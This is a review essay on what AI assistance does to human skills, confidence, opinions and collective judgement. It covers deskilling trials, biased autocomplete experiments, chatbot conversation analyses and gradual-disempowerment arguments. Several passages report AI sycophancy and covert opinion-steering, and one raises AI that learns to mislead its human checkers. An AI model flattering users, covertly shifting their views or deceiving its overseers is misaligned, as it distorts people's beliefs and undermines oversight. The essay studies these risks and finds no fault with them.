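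The programmers who had been given AI for the tasks scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent so long writing questions to it, in one case as much as 11 minutes. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

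Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Four people got the AI to write all their code and pasted it in. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and did worst on the quiz, at 24 per cent. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 per cent in 22 minutes. Two people started in almost the same way as the first group, by getting the AI to write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it. They scored 86 per cent.

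The groups had only two, four and seven people, so the results describe some programmers more than programmers in general. People who ask follow-up questions might have learned Trio anyway. But the results do show that at least two people understood the code an AI wrote for them.

In early trials on the first recruitment website Shen and Tamkin used, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another website and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that just ask people not to use AI may be comparing AI users with other AI users, which would tend to hide any effect AI has.

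All of these tests came soon after people had used the AI. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test after 45 days to see what they remembered. Those who had used ChatGPT did worse. This makes it harder to say that the effects of using AI pass within minutes, but the students had failed to learn new material, not lost knowledge they had before the trial.

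### When AI makes no difference afterwards, or helps

Some trials found no loss of ability once the AI was taken away. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people did better while they had AI assistance and were then neither better nor worse without it. Shen and Tamkin cite two similar results from office work. Wu and colleagues found that AI helped people write performance reviews, welcome emails and the like, but they did no better on later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants with no technical background so that they could do data science, and compared it to an exoskeleton because the extra ability went away when the AI did. Such help does no harm if people's own abilities stay the same, unless they come to believe the extra ability is their own.

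In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a strategy game in which they tried to hold as many discs as possible. They played better with AI assistance, but it gave them no reliable advantage in later games without it. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people), perhaps because the surest way to score well with the AI was to play whatever move it suggested. But participants who thought aloud to the AI on at least 40 per cent of their turns held 1.78 more discs per unaided game than people who had never had the AI. They chose to think aloud, so we can't tell whether doing so helped them or whether better players are more likely to do it.

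In one randomised trial, practising with AI clearly improved people's later unaided work. Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Not Cheating*, asked people to practise writing cover letters, some with an AI tool and some without. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters on their own, even a day later, although they had put less effort into the practice. Lira and colleagues think the AI helped by showing people good examples, and just seeing a good example worked about as well.

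The trials may disagree because people can learn more from some finished products than from others. Someone can learn a lot about writing a cover letter by reading a good one, but the answer 17/20 shows almost nothing about how to add fractions. If so, the effect of AI on learning depends on how much the finished product teaches, as well as on whether the person asks for hints or answers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, unaided ability is generally flat or lower after AI assistance, and that a lot depends on how the interaction is designed. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

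### Doctors who already had the skill

None of the trials so far tested people on work they had done for years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) came much closer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was active on some days and not on others, so the researchers could look at how the doctors did without it.

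In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

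A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. No group of doctors went without AI over the same six months, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share were men, who have more. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

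Workload is one possible explanation. The study covered 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. If the doctors were doing that many more examinations, they may have been more tired or rushed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

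It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They found six cancers before and eight after. There were too few cases to rule out harm, but the results don't suggest that doctors had begun to overlook the most serious ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with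 AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last.

The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could wear off once the AI is gone. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less widely on days when the AI is off, without having lost the ability to search. That would still be bad for patients examined on those days, but the remedy would be very different from retraining a doctor who could no longer recognise an adenoma.

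But the Norwegian trial offers only limited reassurance. AI made no difference to how much the experienced doctors found, so they may have hardly relied on it, in which case it would be unlikely to weaken their skills. The less experienced doctors did rely on it, but they were also still learning. Their last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, and the experience they gained in between could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Individual results varied, and among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

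A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI didn't decline over that time, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result a reassuring signal. The problem of ordinary learning applies here too, since the doctors had three years to improve.

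*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and doctors' diagnostic reasoning and classes the Polish result as a "signal", Sánchez's term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That seems about right. The result is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it isn't enough to say that AI deskills them, particularly now that the Norwegian trial did not find the same effect.

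### Brain scans and surveys

Some of the best-known evidence is weaker than any of this. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions than those who wrote unaided. Only 18 people came back for the session in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it, and critics have published objections to the sample size and the analysis. Even if the measurements are sound, a person's brain would presumably also be less active while she used a calculator, and this wouldn't tell us what she could do without one. In a survey, Gerlich (2025) found that frequent AI users had worse critical thinking and offloaded more of their thinking, but people who find critical thinking difficult have more reason to use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues' 2026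 survey is also correlational, so it can't settle which came first.

### Skills, capacities and time

Psychologists who reviewed the research in 2026 concluded that AI threatens skills more than core capacities. Adding fractions is a skill, whereas holding several numbers in mind is a capacity that people use for many tasks. The experiments fit this conclusion, but almost all of them tested a particular skill, so they could hardly have contradicted it. Thirteen minutes with GPT-5 is also very unlikely to change anyone's capacity for reasoning. If people lost only skills, they could probably regain them with practice, as long as they noticed the loss and had a reason to practise.

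It is less clear whether judgement is a general ability or a skill that improves with use. When Ruth weighs a job offer, she probably relies partly on general abilities, such as keeping two considerations in mind at once. But noticing that an argument assumes something false about her, or thinking of a drawback nobody has mentioned, looks more like a skill. Liu and colleagues' reading questions tested something a little like this, and people who had just used AI did worse on them. However, those questions offered four options, one of them correct, whereas Ruth has to come up with the options herself.

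Nobody has yet followed users of a general-purpose chatbot for long enough to detect a slow loss. In most of the randomised trials, the unaided test came within minutes or hours of using the AI, and the longest gap was Barcaui's 45 days. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers eleven quarters of records from a commercial learning platform, and concludes that students now spend less time on maths problems and learn less from them. But nobody assigned those students to use AI, so the paper infers AI's effect from differences between problems and between supervised and unsupervised work. The longest follow-up of people with an established skill is Okumura and colleagues' three years, but their AI only marked possible growths on a screen and didn't argue with the doctors or tell them what to conclude. We can't tell from these studies how well Ruth could think of considerations by herself after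 five years of getting them from an AI.

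## Do people know how much of their thinking the AI has done?

If Ruth knew that an AI had supplied most of her considerations for five years, she could start to practise thinking of her own, and she could re-examine the ones that still influence her. Suppose she believes she would be bored in a small company because an AI suggested it two years ago, after she complained about one dull week. Unless she remembers where the belief came from, she won't know to re-examine it, so belief offloading that she doesn't notice is likely to last.

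### Confidence after getting help

Psychologists first studied this kind of mistake with search engines. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2015 that looking things up on the internet inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge. Adrian Ward made a similar claim in his 2021 paper, *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*. Someone who has just looked up how a pension transfer works may feel that she understands pensions, even though she mostly knows how to look them up.

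People who use chatbots, which supply reasoning as well as facts, also overrate themselves. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had people solve LSAT questions with ChatGPT. Participants did better with its help, but not as well as they thought. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, also found that people using AI were more confident than their accuracy justified.

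But a person can overrate her answers even when she knows the AI produced them. If Ruth submits ChatGPT's answers to 20 problems and expects 18 to be right, she may just think too highly of ChatGPT. To find out whether people credit themselves with the AI's work, researchers have to ask them separately about their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence as they planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 146 people to see GPT-4's advice on two of four events, and 154 people to plan all four alone. Everyone rated their confidence before and after planning each event.

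Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised their confidence in themselves, but the evidence is mixed. After planning, average self-confidence was the same with or without advice. People who started out unsure of themselves ended up more confident than similar people who worked alone, but the advice seems to have lowered the confidence of people who started out sure.

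The question about confidence was also ambiguous. Someone who copied a good plan could reasonably say she was confident in planning the event because the plan was good. A better test is whether she expects to do well without help. Everyone planned the last event alone, and people who had seen advice earlier were no more confident than the others. So there is no sign that they had mistaken the AI's ability for their own, though they had only had its help twice.

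Even people with reasonable confidence can miss something, however. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the AI's advice. People who saw the advice wrote fuller plans, covering 55.5 per cent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5 per cent for people who didn't. But they included only 17.9 per cent of the removed steps, compared with 24.7 per cent. (ChatGPT did the scoring, so these figures may be a little off.)

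If Ruth gets stuck while planning a trip alone, she has a reason to think harder, which she lacks when AI gives her a plan that already looks complete. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers the general explanation that fluent AI answers reduce the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, especially if they are new to the subject.

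Advice doesn't always make people worse at judging how well they are doing, though. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to get advice, and among those who took it, more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans. But in the second experiment, where people couldn't choose, more confident people wrote more complete plans with or without advice.

### Opinions that shift while people write

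People usually know when they have asked an AI for a plan. They may be less aware of help they didn't ask for, such as an email program's suggestions for finishing a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third worked alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

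In a survey afterwards, 35 per cent of the people who had written alone said that social media was good for society, as did 45 per cent of those whose assistant had praised it. The favourable assistant moved opinion by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved it by 0.19 the other way. These effects are small. A random person who had used the favourable assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a random person who had written alone about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the assistant had no effect.

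Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions supported their existing view, only 10 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced, and even when the suggestions opposed it, only 30 per cent did. Most people didn't think the assistant had affected their argument. About 34 per cent of those whose view it supported said it had, compared with about 20 per cent of the rest.

Most people who denied that the assistant had changed their opinion could have been right, because the favourable assistant needed to change only one person's answer in ten to raise the survey figure from 35 to 45 per cent. Their denials are less believable for what they wrote. The posts shifted by about half a standard deviation, and even people who spent four to six minutes writing were affected.

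People may find such changes hard to notice because they misremember what they used to think. At the end of the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed about social media beforehand. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the groups should have given about the same answers. But the assistants had shifted these answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some people had apparently revised their memory of the old opinion to fit the new one.

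*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who used an assistant that favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions shifted too.

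These people may have changed their minds because they read some good arguments, as Ruth did when the AI mentioned her patients, but the content of the arguments can't explain the whole shift. When the researchers showed another group the AI's arguments as a list before they wrote, the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before it, so they didn't rely on anyone's memory. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people with a biased assistant shifted towards its side, while those of people without one stayed the same. Most of those who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

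Some participants read a warning about the bias before they started, and others learned about it straight after writing, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on these experiments and the 2023 one, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

This complicates the case for keeping track of where one's beliefs came from. If Ruth finds out that an AI gave her the idea about small companies, she can re-examine it, but she won't necessarily find it less convincing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause of the shift. People may infer their opinions partly from what they have written, or the AI's side of the argument may come to mind more easily afterwards. Nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or whether it grows with repeated use.

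People can see an AI's influence more clearly if they answer first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed. People who do this know that they have changed their answer, but a writer who sees an AI's suggestion before she has finished her sentence may never find out how she would have finished it.

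### What people say about their own work

When an AI does most of a task, many people say so. Sarah Baldeo, a PhD candidate at Middlesex University, had 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada use AI programs for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. Business News This Week reports that 58 per cent agreed that the AI "did most of the thinking". This doesn't necessarily contradict the writing experiments, because it is much easier to notice that an AI has written a whole plan than that it has influenced half a sentence. But nobody measured how much of the thinking the AI had done, so we can't tell which participants were right.

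Participants who said the AI had done most of the thinking also reported less confidence in their own reasoning and felt that the ideas were less their own. Those who changed, challenged or rejected its suggestions reported more confidence and a stronger sense of authorship. Baldeo concludes that the problem is passive acceptance, not AI use itself. That may be right, but her results are correlational, and low confidence could cause passive acceptance as well as result from it. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, people who doubted their planning ability were more likely to ask for advice.

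Baldeo's recruitment methods and business interests are also reasons for caution about her study. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that she recruited people through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, so they may not be typical workers. She is also the chief executive of ID Quotient, an advisory firm. Its press release (ID Quotient, 2026) presented the study as showing that the benefits of AI depend on how people use it, a conclusion that may well help such a firm.

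Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of tasks. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critical thinking when they had more confidence in themselves. Some of the reduced thinking may be sensible, because a task that an AI does well needs less checking, but we can't tell from the survey whether the AI deserved people's confidence.

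Lee and colleagues knew that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked about visible signs of it, such as checking an answer against other sources. They also gave participants examples of critical thinking at the start, which will have helped people recognise it but may also have encouraged them to report it.

Even with these precautions, the survey depends on people knowing what they did. If Ruth accepts an answer without realising that she never examined it, she won't report this, and she may remember thinking it over. An outside observer could make the opposite mistake because, as Lee and colleagues point out, someone may leave an AI's text unedited after considering it carefully and finding nothing to change.

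### Signs in real conversations

Researchers can rely less on self-reports by studying what people type to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for ready-made romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

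Only about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

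Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In about one in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In about one in 5,600, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which a user's value judgements had actually been displaced, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. They could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had adopted an AI's view of her marriage without noticing would have reported no harm. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't have detected an opinion that changed gradually over a hundred conversations.

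Users' ratings suggest that many people don't notice. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which feel like any other belief to the person who holds them. Conversations in which users had acted against their values were rated much lower, presumably because many of those users had realised that something was wrong. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and some users may have been pleased because they wanted the AI to decide for them.

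Flattery could be part of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted beliefs most often by agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom by making things up. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which 11 AI models endorsed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more, and often described the models that gave those answers as "objective" or "fair".

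Anthropic was studying its own product. Sharma and McCain both worked there, and Claude models classified the conversations. The company has an interest in finding low rates, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check, though they can apply the published instructions to other chatbots. In the main test of the classifier, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues say that their rates aren't precise.

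### Does expertise help?

Requarth argues that noticing an AI's mistakes, as Ruth would if it recommended a dangerous dose, is a different skill from noticing its influence on you. When an AI criticises one part of a draft, the writer starts thinking about that part even if she rejects the criticism. Similarly, if a chatbot treats Ruth's job offer as a question about career growth, her knowledge of pharmacy won't help her notice that she used to think of it as a question about patients.

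Requarth's best evidence comes from estate agents. Researchers showed them property listings with altered prices, and the prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and the neighbourhood.

Requarth's other examples show that experts can be influenced, but not whether they knew it. A roll of loaded dice influenced the sentences that German legal professionals gave. Of 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with a computer aid.

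Understanding the machine may not help much either. In 1997, Fogg and Nass told some people that a computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing a guessing game. Those people still rated their performance higher than people who got neutral feedback. Requarth reports that in Fernandes and colleagues' study, participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Requarth concludes that this knowledge made their self-assessment worse, but these participants may also have differed from the others in other ways.

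Still, expertise probably offers some protection, because someone who already knows what a good answer should contain can notice when part of it is missing. In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, people who were more confident in their planning included more of the steps the researchers had removed, whether or not they received advice. Confidence isn't the same as skill, but these people also wrote more complete plans.

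Requarth would most like to see a study that follows scientists who use AI in their own field, to find out whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. Researchers would need to record the scientists' views before the scientists started using AI, because they might later misremember them, as some of Jakesch and colleagues' participants apparently did within minutes.

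## Why does it matter to others whether a user judges independently?

If Ruth accepts an AI's bad advice about her pension, she bears most of the loss herself. But other people also rely on her judgement when colleagues ask her opinion, when she votes, and perhaps one day when she sits on a jury. Groups can be more accurate than their members, but only when the members make different mistakes. Suppose a hospital asks its staff how many flu patients to expect in January. Some will guess too high and others too low, so their errors will partly cancel out in the average. If they all guess too high because they read the same article, the average will be too high as well.

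Following the AI can be best for each person and still leave the group worse off. When Ruth was right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, she did best by following it. But if eleven people like her vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If they all follow the AI, they will be right 90 per cent of the time, however many of them there are.

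Real people's mistakes are never fully independent. Suppose n people estimate the same number, their errors are about the same size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When n people's errors are independent, the variance of their average is one person's variance divided by n. A correlation of r between their errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared errors don't cancel. The average of 1,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.1 therefore has the same variance as the average of about 10 independent people (1,000 / 100.9). A million people would also be equivalent to only about 10, since the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r.

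A correlation of 0.1 arises if one AI model's mistakes account for just a tenth of the variance in each person's errors. If the 1,000 people were split evenly between three models with unrelated mistakes, they would be worth about 29 independent people, but models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes. Researchers call reliance on the same few systems "algorithmic monoculture", and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that it can produce correlated errors in practice.

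AI may also make each person more accurate, which could make up for the higher correlation between their errors. Suppose 1,000 people working alone are each typically out by 10 patients, and their errors correlate at 0.1. The average of their estimates will typically be out by about 3.2. If AI reduces each person's typical error to 5 but raises the correlation to 0.8, the average will typically be out by about 4.5, so the group does worse even though each person does better. If the correlation rises only to 0.3, the average will typically be out by about 2.7, and the group improves too.

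### Does AI make people more alike?

An AI that pushes many people's opinions slightly in the same direction can make their collective judgement much less accurate. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant that praised social media moved opinions by only 0.22 standard deviations. But if 1,000 otherwise independent people shared an error of that size, their average would be only about as accurate as that of 20 independent people. An ordinary chatbot may not favour one side so consistently, though.

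Most other studies look at how similar people's work becomes. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more alike. It also reports three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which essays by people added two to eight times as much diversity to a collection as essays by GPT-4. These three studies are less relevant to Ruth, because they compare people with an AI working alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the earlier studies it reviews have this limitation.

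How similar people's work becomes seems to depend on which part of it they hand over to AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study, measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the others in its group. When AI supplied the ideas, average similarity was 0.036 higher than among people working alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. When people came up with the ideas themselves and used AI for other parts, the difference was 0.007, which could easily be due to chance.

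Similar wording also needn't mean similar opinions. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Content can also become more uniform while the wording still varies. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI text won't flag the article because she wrote every sentence, even though the list came from the model. Journalists who all read Google's top results have long produced something similar, though with more effort.

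None of these writing studies measured whether people's *errors* became more alike, which is what the formula requires. If 1,000 people get the same correct answer to a pension calculation, their agreement does no harm.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, came closer by measuring the range of factual claims that AI systems make. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, broke the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped those with the same meaning. Their diversity score depends on how often each claim appears. A model that made four claims equally often would score 4. If it made one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, it would score about 1.2.

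Diversity had increased substantially over three years, which counts against the idea that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. But every system was still less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Few people read 40 pages, so an AI's answer may be broader than what they would otherwise see, though a wider range of claims may also include more false ones. Letting models consult web pages increased their diversity, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

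An AI can also show people considerations they would never have thought of, as it did when it mentioned Ruth's patients. But if the same model gives every pharmacist the same five considerations, each may consider more than before while the profession as a whole considers fewer. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment followed this pattern, so a benefit to each user doesn't show that the group benefits.

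### How private reliance could shrink shared knowledge

If people stop looking for rare ideas, the next generation may not know that those ideas exist. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a community whose members learn about the world by paying full price for a sample from the whole range of knowledge or less for an AI's sample, which leaves out the extremes. Public beliefs depend on the 100 most recent samples. They converge on the truth when AI offers no discount, but end up 2.3 times further from it when the discount is 20 per cent.

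People can prevent this if they value rare ideas enough to make the effort to find them. But Peterson suggests that people who see only common ideas may conclude that the others aren't worth finding. The figure of 2.3 depends on the model's settings, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that AI leaves out the extremes. Wright and colleagues' findings give that assumption some support, though perhaps less than they would have three years earlier.

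*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, which could operate even if AI gave excellent advice. Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon working out why a patient reacted badly to two drugs. She helps the patient and learns something about the drugs that other pharmacists could use, but almost all of her reward comes from helping the patient. If an AI tells her what to do for the patient, she has little reason to spend the afternoon on the problem, and other pharmacists don't learn what she would have discovered.

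The model assumes that people need both general knowledge, such as how drugs work, and knowledge of the particular case, which is useless without general knowledge. People produce both kinds through the same effort, but AI supplies only advice about the case. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep replacing it. When they make less effort, the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less rewarding for those who come next.

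Whether the stock of general knowledge disappears depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When very little of the stock remains, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock shrinks towards nothing. If the elasticity is 2, effort only halves, and the stock recovers.

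With an elasticity above 4, a community that starts with enough shared knowledge can avoid its collapse if AI advice isn't too accurate. Past a certain level of accuracy, that knowledge collapses however much the community starts with. With an elasticity below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate advice still reduces shared knowledge and, beyond some point, makes people worse off overall.

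Several things could block the collapse. Professional standards can require people to keep learning whether or not they benefit from it. Better ways of pooling what people discover also help, although with diminishing returns. Once the pool is large, a community has to square its size to tolerate AI advice twice as precise. AI might also produce general knowledge itself, as it can in areas such as formal proofs, where a computer can check the result. In the model, this stops shared knowledge from falling to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after a temporary ban, but that would be hard to defend to a patient who needs accurate advice today.

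The model is purely theoretical, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that it doesn't estimate the crucial elasticity. They also argue that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems whose solutions others can use. If Ruth used her free afternoon to study a new drug, her colleagues might gain more than they lost. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

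The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release, as Acemoglu and colleagues' model would predict. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. If so, they would still be making discoveries, but strangers would have more trouble finding them.

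Independent judgement may offer some protection. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI, which in turn learns from the population. The simulations build on Rogers' paradox, in which copying is easier than learning independently but needn't leave a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep knowledge up to date. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves if copying it failed. This requires people to notice the failure, and Jones and colleagues' participants often didn't without feedback.

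### Can people check an AI they rely on?

Proposals for making AI safe often include a person who checks what a system does. Suppose a hospital's AI wrongly approves one prescription in 100, and Ruth, the pharmacist who checks its approvals, misses one in ten of its mistakes. Then only one prescription in 1,000 will be wrongly approved by both. But Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time when they consulted the assistant. If Ruth did the same, one prescription in 125 would be wrongly approved by both. She would catch only one in five of the AI's mistakes, although every prescription would carry her signature.

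A user checking an AI's approval of a prescription might ask it to explain its decision. But if it has misread the patient's kidney results, its explanation may well repeat the mistake. Her judgement could also depend on the AI indirectly, if the same model taught her which drug interactions are dangerous. A second AI could help her check the first if it made different mistakes. The danger is greater if an AI has learned to mislead its checkers, because it will tend to make the mistakes they are most likely to miss.

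Companies also use people's ratings to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave unusually high ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs, so training on such ratings could reward an AI for misleading people.

### When institutions no longer need people's judgement

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI trying to seize power. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't work without human labour and thought. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order, and officials use discretion when they apply the law.

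If AI does this work, governments no longer depend on people's willingness to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions in this direction, since those that keep humans making the decisions will be slower and more expensive. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Official reviews of those systems might also depend on AI.

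Kulveit and colleagues mostly have in mind AI that replaces people, but surrendering judgement could have much the same effect even if people kept their jobs. An official who approves whatever a system recommends no longer exercises the discretion that might have stopped a bad policy. The same applies to voters who get both their information and their conclusions from AI. Human discretion also allows corruption and prejudice, so losing some of it could be an improvement. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI-run state might be less corrupt and more efficient, but they worry that people might then be unable to change its direction.

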